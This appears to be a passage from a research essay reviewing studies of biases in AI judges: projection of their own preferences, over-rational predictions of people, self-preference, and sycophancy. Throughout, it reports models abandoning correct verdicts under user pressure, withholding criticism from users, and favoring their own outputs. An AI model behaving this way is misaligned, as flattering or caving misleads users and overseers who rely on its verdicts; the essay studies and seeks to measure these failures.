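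The formula also assumes that the part of the prediction that doesn't come from the judge's own view is correct. But a judge can keep its own view out entirely and still be wrong about people, for example by estimating their pull at 0.5 when it is 0.2. A biased prediction can therefore come from projection or from a wrong estimate of the rater, and there is some evidence for each.

### The false-consensus experiments

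People tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested four models from early 2024 for this effect, using four stories from a 1977 psychology experiment. In one, a professor lets the class vote on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three who share a grade. Each model played 40 students with different names, genders and nationalities, and estimated what percentage of people would agree with each student's choice.

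The models' own choices varied too little to be useful (GPT-4 chose to write alone when playing each of the 40 students), so Choi and colleagues told each model which option it had chosen. They compared its estimates of how many people would choose an option when told it had chosen that option and when told it had chosen the other. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would write alone when told it had chosen to do so, and 40% when told it had chosen the group, an effect of 20 points. The table shows all the effects in percentage points, along with the human results from 1977.

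| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper (alone or in a group) | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket (sign or not) | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket (pay or contest) | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space research (vote for or against) | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Twelve of the 16 model effects were statistically significant, but they averaged about 11 points, compared with 19 for people.

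It's unclear how much this tells us about judges. The models read about the preferences in the prompt rather than holding them, and one student's choice is a little evidence that others would choose the same option. The models were also playing students, and a faithful imitation of a student would include the student's false consensus. The experiment does show that a choice labelled as the model's own can shift its forecast of other people's choices.

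Choi and colleagues then tried to weaken the effect by changing the prompt. Giving the model an argument against its assigned choice often reversed the effect. On the supermarket story, the effect went from 25.5 to −29.5 for Claude 3 and from 40.5 to −33.0 for Mixtral. These models now gave an option a lower share when it was their assigned choice, and the distortion was about as large as before. Having GPT-4 reason before answering cut the effect from 20.0 to 0.3 on the space story but barely changed it on the supermarket story. When GPT-4 also had to reconsider its reasoning, the supermarket effect rose to 24.5.

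*TASTE* found signs of projection in a task much more like ordinary judging, but mistaken beliefs about the researchers could also explain them.

Projection isn't inevitable, at least in people. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 participants alternated between making choices and predicting someone else's. The researchers fitted the same eight parameters to each person's choices and predictions, and none correlated significantly between the two roles. The largest correlation was 0.20. With so few people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.23 to be significant, so the study could have missed weak projection.

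### Expecting people to be too rational

Models can also be wrong about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, then compared the predictions with recorded choices on 9,831 problems. They defined the rational choice as the one with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. A 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so it is the rational choice over a certain $5, but many people would take the $5.

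When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximised expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with those same choices. GPT-4o's predictions still contained information about people, since they had a correlation of 0.61 with what people actually chose.

Reasoning made some forecasts worse. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human choices rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, but its mean squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160, probably because its reasoned predictions were all-or-nothing. If 60% of people take a gamble, predicting that everyone will take it gets the majority right but misses the share by 40 points.

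Liu and colleagues also asked the models what "you" would choose, to simulate a participant. GPT-4o's choices correlated with expected value at 0.90, almost the same correlation as for its predictions. Projection would produce this similarity, but so would assuming that people maximise expected value. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn this assumption from edited text, which contains fewer mistakes than real life. People also overestimate how rational others are. When models and people inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated with the human ones at 0.97. The models may therefore have learned people's expectations of each other rather than their actual behaviour.

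In one variation, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o predict the choices of monkeys. These predictions were less rational and closer to what people had really chosen. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational choices, but it didn't do so for human participants.

Newer models also follow expected value closely when they choose between gambles themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, correlated with expected value at 0.86 to 1, compared with 0.14 for people. No leading model's choices correlated with people's choices above 0.42. The study used three pairs of gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value, so the contrast is larger than it would be on typical gambles.

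Models also differ from people in ways that "too rational" doesn't describe. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning moves models towards maximizing expected value. But reasoning models also avoided gambles with unknown odds almost completely, and reversed the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it.

Context can sway models heavily too. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt framed the purchase as something like a treat instead of a routine replacement. Such framing moves people in the same direction. The theory of human choice tested in the paper says this happens because people care less about price and more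 about quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both changes. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) offered players a default option in a game. It raised people's average earnings from 161 points to 175, and GPT-4o Mini's from 143 to 180.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes that human decisions consist of a rational baseline plus a correction, and that models compute only the baseline. This fits the results on gambles with stated odds but is hard to reconcile with models that respond strongly to framing and defaults. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that advanced models were often rational on tasks about beliefs but became more human-like on tasks about preferences. The newer studies tested the models' own choices, so they don't show whether current models still overestimate how rational other people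 will be.

For a judge, the corresponding mistake would be to predict that raters check every fact and follow the rubric exactly. Suppose the judge in the worked model has no pull towards long answers and predicts that raters have none either, when the correct prediction is 0.2. Its verdicts are fair to the answers despite this error, and they would become less fair if it learned more about the raters.

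### Self-preference

Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to favor its own output beyond what quality warrants. A strong model may often pick its own answers because they are often better, so researchers look at questions where the judge's answer is worse than a competing one. A judge that still picks its own answer may be favoring itself, but it also got these questions wrong, so it may be unable to tell which answer is better.

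Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. On each such question, they replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer and asked the judge again. Their measure is the average difference:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own losing answers an average probability of 54.1%. It gave other models' losing answers about 34%, so only 20 points were attributable to self-preference. The same subtraction reduced Llama-3.1-8B's figure from 32.9% to −4.7 points, meaning it picked other models' losing answers slightly more often than its own.

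Roytburg and colleagues reanalyzed 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies in this way. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty and leave the rest unexplained. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though larger Qwen models still favored themselves on several tasks. The models are now old, and on open-ended tasks other language models decided which answer was worse.

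The control may remove more than uncertainty. It removes anything that applies equally to another model's losing answer, including an error that both models share. A judge that rates a wrong answer as correct will probably predict that a competent rater would choose it too, so asking for a prediction may not correct this kind of error.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it picked a designated answer when other models had written both. Of 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%.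 For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%.

This baseline doesn't correct for a judge's preference for a particular style. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict, whatever style it prefers. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes them would seem to favor its own answers even if it never recognised them.

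In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed the effect of writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores. After these changes, the average difference was 0.003 points.

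Next, they labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, while the true author had no measurable effect. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

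Both Roytburg and colleagues and Chae and colleagues asked judges for their own verdicts. Whether a predictive question would weaken either effect is untested.

### Does predictive wording hide the bias?

A judge that predicts the human verdict can present its own bias as the rater's. For example, a judge biased toward detail might write that the rater will prefer answer B because it is more detailed. Someone reading that reason might conclude that the raters need better instructions, when the bias is actually the judge's. If the judge instead gave its own verdict and wrote that B is better because it is more detailed, a designer could ask whether detail should count.

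*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) shows how little can be learned about real people from such reasons. When simulating people's design preferences, models gave very similar answers whether the person had a detailed profile or no features at all. The personas built from experts' theses had similarly little effect on judgments. Many of the models' reasons read like impersonal guidelines, such as advice to make things more accessible to non-native speakers, while people more often mentioned what they found useful or enjoyable about the design as a whole. It's unclear from the reasons whether these guidelines are the model's own standards or its picture of an average person.

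Asking a judge for its own verdict isn't fully transparent either, because the reasons it writes may not include what influenced that verdict. But those reasons do present the preference as the judge's own, so a designer who disagrees with it knows what to correct.

The best reply to this worry is that a prediction can be checked. If a judge rates answer B's style as more pleasant, there may be no fact that could prove it wrong. If it predicts that 70% of a group of raters will prefer the longer answer, a designer can ask them. Suppose the designer collects verdicts on 400 independent pairs of equally good answers and the raters choose the longer one 55% of the time. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the 15-point gap. Liu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to show that models predict people will act more rationally than they do. *PrivacySIM* (2026) compared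 simulated privacy decisions with those of real users. Even with information about users' attitudes and past experiences, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right only 40.4% of the time.

But checking requires human verdicts, and designers often use an AI judge because they have few of them. A general accuracy score isn't enough, either. If only one pair in ten has a large difference in length, a judge could get all of those pairs wrong and still score 85% by getting 94% of the others right. The designer needs to check the pairs where the suspected feature could decide the verdict.

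The check also assumes that raters already have a settled view to compare with the prediction. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) points out that most methods for validating simulated preferences assume this, although people may form their preferences while answering. Raters should therefore give their verdicts before they see the judge's prediction, because some may otherwise adopt it and make it look more accurate than it was.

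### Telling a biased rater from a projecting judge

If a judge's predictions favor long answers, the raters may favor them, the judge itself may favor them, or the judge may be wrong about what the raters prefer. To find out, a designer needs to measure how much length affects the judge's own verdicts, its predictions and the raters' verdicts on the same items.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, developed a method that a designer could adapt for this. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. For each judge, they fitted the weights that best turned its attribute comparisons into its overall verdicts:

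P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + sum of weight × attribute comparison)

Each attribute comparison records which response has more of the attribute, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability, as in a reward model. When Cao and colleagues fitted a judge's weights on different halves of the data, the weights were nearly the same (a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99). The weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. So judges have stable priorities of their own that could influence their predictions of the human verdict.

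Cao and colleagues fitted weights to judges' own verdicts and to reference labels. They didn't ask for predictions, but a designer could fit a third set of weights to those. Rearranging the formula from the worked model then gives the share that leaks:

w = (b_p − b_h) / (b_m − b_h)

If the pull is 0.4 for the prediction, 0.2 for the raters and 0.6 for the judge, w is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.5. The formula is useless when the judge and the raters have the same pull, because accurate prediction and projection then look identical. It also can't distinguish projection from a mistaken estimate, since a judge that doesn't project but wrongly estimates the raters' pull at 0.4 would give the same numbers.

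Using several judges helps distinguish these explanations. The table shows what three judges with different pulls would predict for raters whose true pull is 0.2.

| Judge's own pull | Accurate prediction | Half the judge's view leaks | All judges believe the raters' pull is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In principle, only projection makes a judge's predictions of human preference rise with its own preference. In practice, a model's tastes and its beliefs about people may come from the same training data. A model whose training data rewarded long answers might both favor them and believe that people do. Comparing judges would then suggest projection, even though the training data had simply produced the same mistake in both the model's tastes and its beliefs.

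The designer can also keep the judge and change the raters. Cao and colleagues found that longer-winded responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so raters with opposite tastes shouldn't be hard to find. Suppose one group has a pull of 0.2, the other has −0.2, and the judge has 0.6. Accurate predictions would differ by 0.4 between the groups. If half of the judge's own view leaked into its predictions, it would predict 0.4 and 0.2, a difference of only 0.2. The prompt has to contain enough past verdicts to show each group's taste, because without them the judge would also predict too small a difference.

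A more direct test would change the judge's own preference without changing anything the rater sees. A designer could do this with the labels that Chae and colleagues used, telling the judge that a response is its own work and that the rater saw no label, then asking for the rater's score. The label should not affect an accurate prediction. If it moves the judge's own scores by 0.43 points and its predictions by 0.2, about half of the effect has carried over into its predictions. Beliefs about how much raters like long answers can't explain such a shift, since the response is identical in both conditions.

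Fitted weights can still miss a bias in how the judge rates the answers on each attribute. When two judges in *JudgeProfile* chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons on average, but on only 64% of those about factual accuracy. A judge that overrates the accuracy of its own answers could give accuracy the same weight as the raters do and still predict the wrong winner. To catch this, the designer would have to compare the judge's attribute ratings with the raters', in addition to comparing the weights.

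## How the asker's opinion sways a judge

The biases discussed so far come from the judge itself or from its beliefs about the rater. An own-judgment question can also go wrong because of the person asking it. Someone who writes "I think this is a strong paper. What do you think?" asks for the model's assessment and reveals their own in the same message. A sycophantic model shifts its verdict towards that opinion and still presents the result as its own. (Training on human choices may encourage this if raters like agreement, which the next section covers.)

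A judge can be right to shift towards the asker's opinion, because that opinion can be evidence. The shift is sycophancy only if it goes further than the evidence justifies. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that answer A is better, and the asker prefers B. If the asker is right about 80% of such pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the odds for A fall from 7:3 to 7:12. The judge should now be only 37% sure of A, so switching to B is reasonable. If the asker is right about 60% of such pairs, the judge should still be 61% sure of A, so it should still choose A.

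*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes prompts that help separate sycophancy from responding to evidence. In one, a professor hopes that a particular answer is correct, which is not evidence that it is. In another, the user suggests an answer after admitting to being wrong almost every time. A judge that responds only to evidence should ignore the professor's hope and, if anything, move away from the unreliable user's answer.

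### A rebuttal in conversation and the same arguments side by side

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked why models that seem to do well as judges give in so easily when a user disagrees. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions from five datasets, reasoning step by step. They then paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model, along with that model's reasoning. The first model was right in about half the pairs, and the other model was right in the rest.

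In the conversational version, the user's next message gave the challenger's full reasoning. In the judging version, the model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and chose the one it judged more accurate. The table shows how often it chose the challenger's answer.

| Model | User's rebuttal (%) | Side by side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 26.5 |
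| GPT-4o mini | 37.6 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0 | 56.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 65.1 | 40.6 |
| Average of all eight | 56.1 | 43.6 |

All eight models except GPT-4o mini chose the challenger more often in conversation than side by side. Llama-3.3-70B gave up a correct original answer 80% of the time in conversation, compared with 43% side by side. The rebuttal contained no phrase like "I think", so putting it in the user's turn was apparently enough to sway the models.

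Wording mattered even more than reasoning. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", the models switched 84.5% of the time, much more often than when they received a full argument. A formal message that also gave no reasons, but asked the model to assess the answer "C" and consider its own earlier analysis, changed only 24.1% of answers. Some of this gap may not be sycophancy, since a model could read "should be" as an instruction.

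Switching often doesn't help if a model can't tell good challenges from bad ones. Kim and Khashabi measured this with

net correction = P(switch | original answer wrong) − P(switch | original answer right)

A model that always switched would score zero. When told bluntly "The answer should be C", models scored about 17 points, because they gave up 93% of their wrong answers but also 76% of their right ones. They scored 21 with the full rebuttal and 24.6 with the side-by-side comparison, the highest of any format. The models are now old, but the remedy takes little effort. A user who disagrees with a verdict can open a new conversation and ask the model to compare both positions, without saying whose they are.

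### Judges under pressure

The models in that experiment defended answers to exam questions. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged nine newer models on their verdicts as judges. The 14 judging tasks included deciding whether a response was safe, whether a statement was toxic and whether a language model had written a text. Each judge first gave a verdict without pressure and then faced as many as ten challenges.

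Some challenges were scripted, ranging from mild doubt to a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed. In the hardest version, another language model read the conversation and tailored each new challenge to it. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the original after one challenge and after ten. On the five-point scale, a score counts as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

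| Challenge | Yes or no, after 1 (%) | Yes or no, after 10 (%) | Five-point, after 1 (%) | Five-point, after 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Expert authority | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| False consensus | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

The study's headline figures are higher. Verdicts changed 25–71% of the time under scripted pressure and 62–91% of the time with the adaptive persuader. Repeating the request or trivially changing it altered only 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

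A judge that gives the same answer when asked again may still change it when someone objects. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable of the nine judges when nobody challenged it, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Disagreement among the judges was a better warning sign. The more evenly they split on an item before any pressure, the more often their verdicts on it changed later (the correlation averaged about 0.59 in magnitude).

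On tasks with known labels, 56–63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure went from right to wrong, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. If a judge is right on 60% of yes-or-no items and changes its verdicts at random, 60% of the changes would go from right to wrong. So the scripted results don't show that judges give in more easily when they are right. But pressure seldom helped, with corrections significantly outnumbering new errors in only three of 60 conditions.

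The items were borderline cases, chosen because judges were likely to be unsure about them. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader changed about the same share as on the borderline cases. The study also had no human comparison, and people might change many of their verdicts too.

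Most AI judges give one verdict with no chance to object, so the asker's opinion can sway them only if it is in the original request. The results matter more for systems that allow appeals, such as a content moderator that reconsiders after a user complains.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested how the phrasing of such a request affects agreement. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices with no correct answer, such as coffee or tea, renting or buying, and which job offer to take. The models had to answer yes or no. The user favored each option in turn, so a model's own preference for coffee, for example, would cancel out.

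For each item, Parikh compared a neutral question ("Is coffee the better choice?") with a statement that ended in a confident tag ("Coffee is the better choice, right?") or a tentative one ("Coffee is the better choice, maybe?"). Of two other forms of the neutral question, one listed both options first and the other asked whether the user should go with coffee. The table shows how often the average model agreed.

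| Form of the request | Neutral (%) | "Right?" (%) | "Maybe?" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one option named | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| Both options named | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with …?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

Nearly every model agreed less with confident users than with tentative ones. When only one option was named, older models tended to agree slightly more if the user added "right?", while many newer ones agreed much less. Agreement rose by 4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, but fell by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

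The same models were still sycophantic when the user expressed the opinion differently. "I've settled on coffee. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 points over the neutral question, and did so in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less with "right?" but 48 points more when the user had settled on an option. Newer models seem to resist a particular wording more than the opinion it conveys, so a developer who tests a judge only with "right?" could easily miss its sycophancy.

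The measured effect also depends on the choice of neutral question. "Right?" lowered agreement by 7 points in the first row, 1 in the second and 17 in the third, mainly because the neutral questions drew different levels of agreement. The models could answer only yes or no, so a "no" might have been a refusal to choose. Comparing "right?" with "maybe?" avoids the problem of the neutral question because the two sentences differ by only one word.

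### Judging a stranger and answering the person concerned

A judge can guess an asker's opinion without being told, because people who describe their own behavior usually hope to hear that they did nothing wrong. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compared how seven models judged the same conduct when it was a stranger's and when it was the user's. They used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict.

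For the independent evaluation, the researchers asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions" and took the majority verdict across five versions of the prompt. To get a reply addressed to the person concerned, they sent the post as the user's own message with no further instruction. GPT-4.1 then labelled whether each response implied that the post's author was in the wrong. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (kappa above 0.75).

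When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it often didn't say so to the user. The share of critical verdicts that disappeared ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, with GPT-5 at 40.6%. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 4% or less for these three models, so random variation can't explain the pattern. Telling the model that the user had been feeling lonely raised the share of critical verdicts that disappeared by 13 percentage points on average.

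On a second set of 400 posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, the models rarely went from disagreement to full agreement. They more often moved to partial agreement or avoided taking a position. Many became even more evasive when given emotional context, especially a negative mood. A test that counts only outright agreement would miss these shifts.

However, the two prompts differ in more than the narrator's identity. Only the first includes an explicit request for an evaluation, so a model might leave out its criticism in the second case partly because it wasn't asked for a verdict. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could add the same instruction to both versions and change only "the narrator's actions" to "my actions". The gap also doesn't show which verdict was fairer, because Claude may have been too harsh in finding fault with 94% of the narrators.

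### Three changes that all look like third-person wording

Researchers often suggest using the third person to reduce sycophancy, but this can mean three different changes to a prompt. A designer can attribute the opinion to someone else ("they believe the answer is B"), give the model another identity ("you are Andrew"), or ask the model to predict what another person would decide. Only the last is a predictive question, so evidence for the other two doesn't automatically support it.

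**Attributing the opinion to someone else.** *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this change with seven small models, adding a wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When the prompt said "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the suggested answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Claiming to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, at most 4.4% for any model.

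Wang, Li and colleagues then compared opinions from a user who claimed some expertise ("I believe") with opinions from a third party with the same expertise ("they believe"). The first-person version produced more sycophancy in all seven models, by 13.6% on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, it also changed the internal state of the last layers, where the answer takes shape, more than the third-person version did. The models had to give their own answer in both versions, so the comparison didn't test how they predict a human verdict.

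A larger study, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026), points the other way. It tested 21 ways of presenting an opinion on 14 models, using about 42,600 factual questions. A wrong answer attributed to an unnamed expert ("An expert in this area said the answer is X") lowered accuracy by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than any opinion the user expressed alone, including "I am an expert in this area. I think the answer is X". Only "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy more, by 0.29 to 0.28. Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may make the model continue a scene instead of answering a question.

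The two studies used different models, question formats and wordings, so it's unclear why their results differ. One possibility is that an expert's statement puts pressure on the model and also gives it a reason to think the answer is correct, whereas "they believe" only removes the user's personal stake. The false consensus in *Jagged Judges*, which was the most effective scripted challenge, was also attributed to third parties. Attributing an opinion to someone other than the user therefore doesn't reliably stop it from swaying a judge.

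Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tried giving a model another identity in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. They used SYCON Bench, which tests how long a model holds its position. In the debate setting, they assigned the model a side on each of 100 topics. The user then replied four times, each time saying "I do not agree with your argument" and asking for the model's thoughts, without giving reasons.

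The "You" prompt described the model as an independent thinker who values honesty and critical reasoning. The "Andrew" prompt gave the same description to a man called Andrew, told the model that it was Andrew, and asked for Andrew's opinion in the first person. The user's disagreement stayed the same.

Hong and colleagues report that the third-person prompt reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in the debates. This figure is the increase in "turn of flip", the average turn at which the model abandons its position, not a drop in the number of models or answers that give in. The table shows this measure for seven of their models and includes a second setting, in which the user's question rests on a false belief that the model should keep correcting.

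| Model | Debate, "You" | Debate, "Andrew" | False belief, "You" | False belief, "Andrew" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | 4.02 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.81 | 4.56 | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.36 | 3.87 | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.27 | 4.40 | 3.28 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 | 4.83 | 3.25 | 3.04 |
| o3-mini | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.09 | 2.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.59 | 4.74 | 3.08 | 3.43 |

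Gemma's gain of about 64% is close to the reported maximum, but Qwen2.5-7B's is far larger, so it's unclear how Hong and colleagues chose that figure. The strongest models had almost no room to improve. On false beliefs, nine of the 11 models tested scored lower with the "Andrew" prompt than with the "You" prompt, although the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference for any of them.

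These results suggest that a named character helps a model play an assigned part, here a debater who succeeds by never changing sides, whatever the merits of the case. A judge has to keep a verdict because it is correct. That task is closer to the false-belief setting, where the character didn't help.

**Asking for a prediction.** The survey experiment by Chapala and colleagues did make this change, but no user stated an opinion, and reduced sycophancy was only one of three possible explanations for its results. Testing it properly would require a stated opinion that the experimenter can reverse. The asker's pull is then

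pull = P(judge approves | asker approves) − P(judge approves | asker disapproves)

The experimenter would measure the pull of the asker's opinion twice, once by asking the judge for its own verdict and once by asking it to predict the human verdict, with the same items and stated opinions each time. If prediction helps, the pull should be smaller the second time. How small it should be depends on whose verdict the judge is predicting.

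### When the person predicted is absent

Suppose a researcher asks an AI judge about a draft paper on a new drug. The trial had only 12 patients, but the draft recommends the drug for everyone. The researcher writes, "I think it's ready to submit." Without that sentence, the judge would give the paper a 40% chance of being ready.

The researcher approves 80% of papers that are ready and 60% of those that aren't, so approval is weak evidence that a paper is ready. It multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.6, or 4/3, which should raise the judge's estimate from 40% to 47%. If the judge goes to 70%, the extra 23 points are sycophancy.

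Now suppose the designer asks the judge to predict the verdict of a strict reviewer who hasn't seen the researcher's message. This reviewer approves 20% of similar papers. If the researcher likes 80% of the papers the reviewer approves and 60% of those the reviewer rejects, learning that the researcher likes a paper should raise the judge's forecast only from 20% to 25%. The small increase reflects the strengths they both see.

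Asking the judge to predict a reviewer's verdict could help because the judge can forecast a rejection without contradicting the researcher. For example, it can say that the reviewer will probably object to the sample size even if the researcher likes the paper. The prediction is also about a specific person, whose past verdicts the judge can weigh against the researcher's enthusiasm.

A judge that predicts a reviewer's verdict on a paper doesn't have to disagree with the researcher who asks, but its answer can still disappoint them, because they probably hope the reviewer will approve the paper. A sycophantic judge can give an optimistic forecast as easily as an optimistic verdict of its own, and a question like "The reviewer will like it, right?" reveals the researcher's hope directly.

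Leaving the opinion out of the judge's prompt is a more direct solution. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of this idea on disputes between the user and somebody else. In one, the prompt labels the two sides "me" and "them" and instructs the model to answer as if it didn't know which was the user. In the other, the prompt uses neutral letters instead, so the model can't identify the user. *SyPS* (2026) also tests an instruction, asking for an "independent judgment rather than following my view". Both instructions rely on the model to disregard what it has read, whereas neutral labels remove the information. In the paper example, a designer could delete "I think it's ready to submit" before either question reaches the judge. This would lose the few points of real evidence in the researcher's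 opinion, but that loss is small if the judge would otherwise overreact by 23 points.

### When the asker is the person predicted

Suppose the designer instead wants to predict whether the researcher will approve the same paper. The researcher approves about two thirds of such papers, so without the message, a reasonable forecast would be a two-thirds chance of approval. But the researcher has called the paper ready and sticks to such opinions 95% of the time, so the correct forecast is 95%.

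| Question about the paper | Correct answer without the opinion | Correct answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it ready? | 40% | 47% |
| Will the strict reviewer approve it? | 20% | 25% |
| Will the researcher approve it? | about 67% | 95% |

In the last row, the judge predicts well by following the stated opinion. Deleting the sentence or telling the judge to think independently would make it less accurate. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) raises a related problem with tests that give a model a user's profile and check whether its answers change to match. Such tests may count personalization, which many users want from an assistant, as sycophancy.

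For the same reason, agreement with the researcher can't show whether the judge has an independent view. Suppose the researcher states an opinion on 100 papers and later makes a final decision on each, and the two match on 95. A program that repeats the opinion would agree with those 95 decisions. A judge that ignored the opinions, spotted every small sample and gave its honest verdict might agree with 60. A benchmark that included the opinions in its prompts and used the researcher's decisions as labels would rank the program above the judge.

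A designer who wants both accurate predictions and independent judgments needs to ask for them in separate conversations. The judge first assesses the paper without seeing the researcher's opinion, then uses that opinion to predict the researcher's decision. If it predicts a 95% chance of approval but its own estimate is 40%, the disagreement is useful. An assistant could tell the researcher that the paper fits their usual standards but that 12 patients are too few to support its recommendation.

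The prediction also has to specify when the researcher decides, because people may change their minds after reading a judge's reasons, as some of the MT-Bench raters were willing to do. The forecast could be 95% for what the researcher would decide now, but much lower for what they would decide after reading the objection about sample size. If the assistant leaves out the objection because of the first forecast, the researcher can't take it into account.

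## Flaws in human verdicts that a predictor learns

A judge can favor agreeable answers even when the person asking for its verdict has expressed no opinion. The user in the conversation being scored has often expressed one, and if raters tend to choose answers that agree with that user, a judge that predicts the raters accurately has to score those answers higher. Hiding the asker's opinion can't prevent this, because the preference comes from the raters' verdicts.

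### From the rater's choice to the trained model

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this preference through RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which a developer trains a model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a comment. One answer agrees and another corrects the mistake. If 60% of raters choose the answer that agrees, perhaps because it seems kinder or they share the belief, a reward model that fits their choices will score it 0.41 higher than the correction, since log(0.6 / 0.4) is 0.41.

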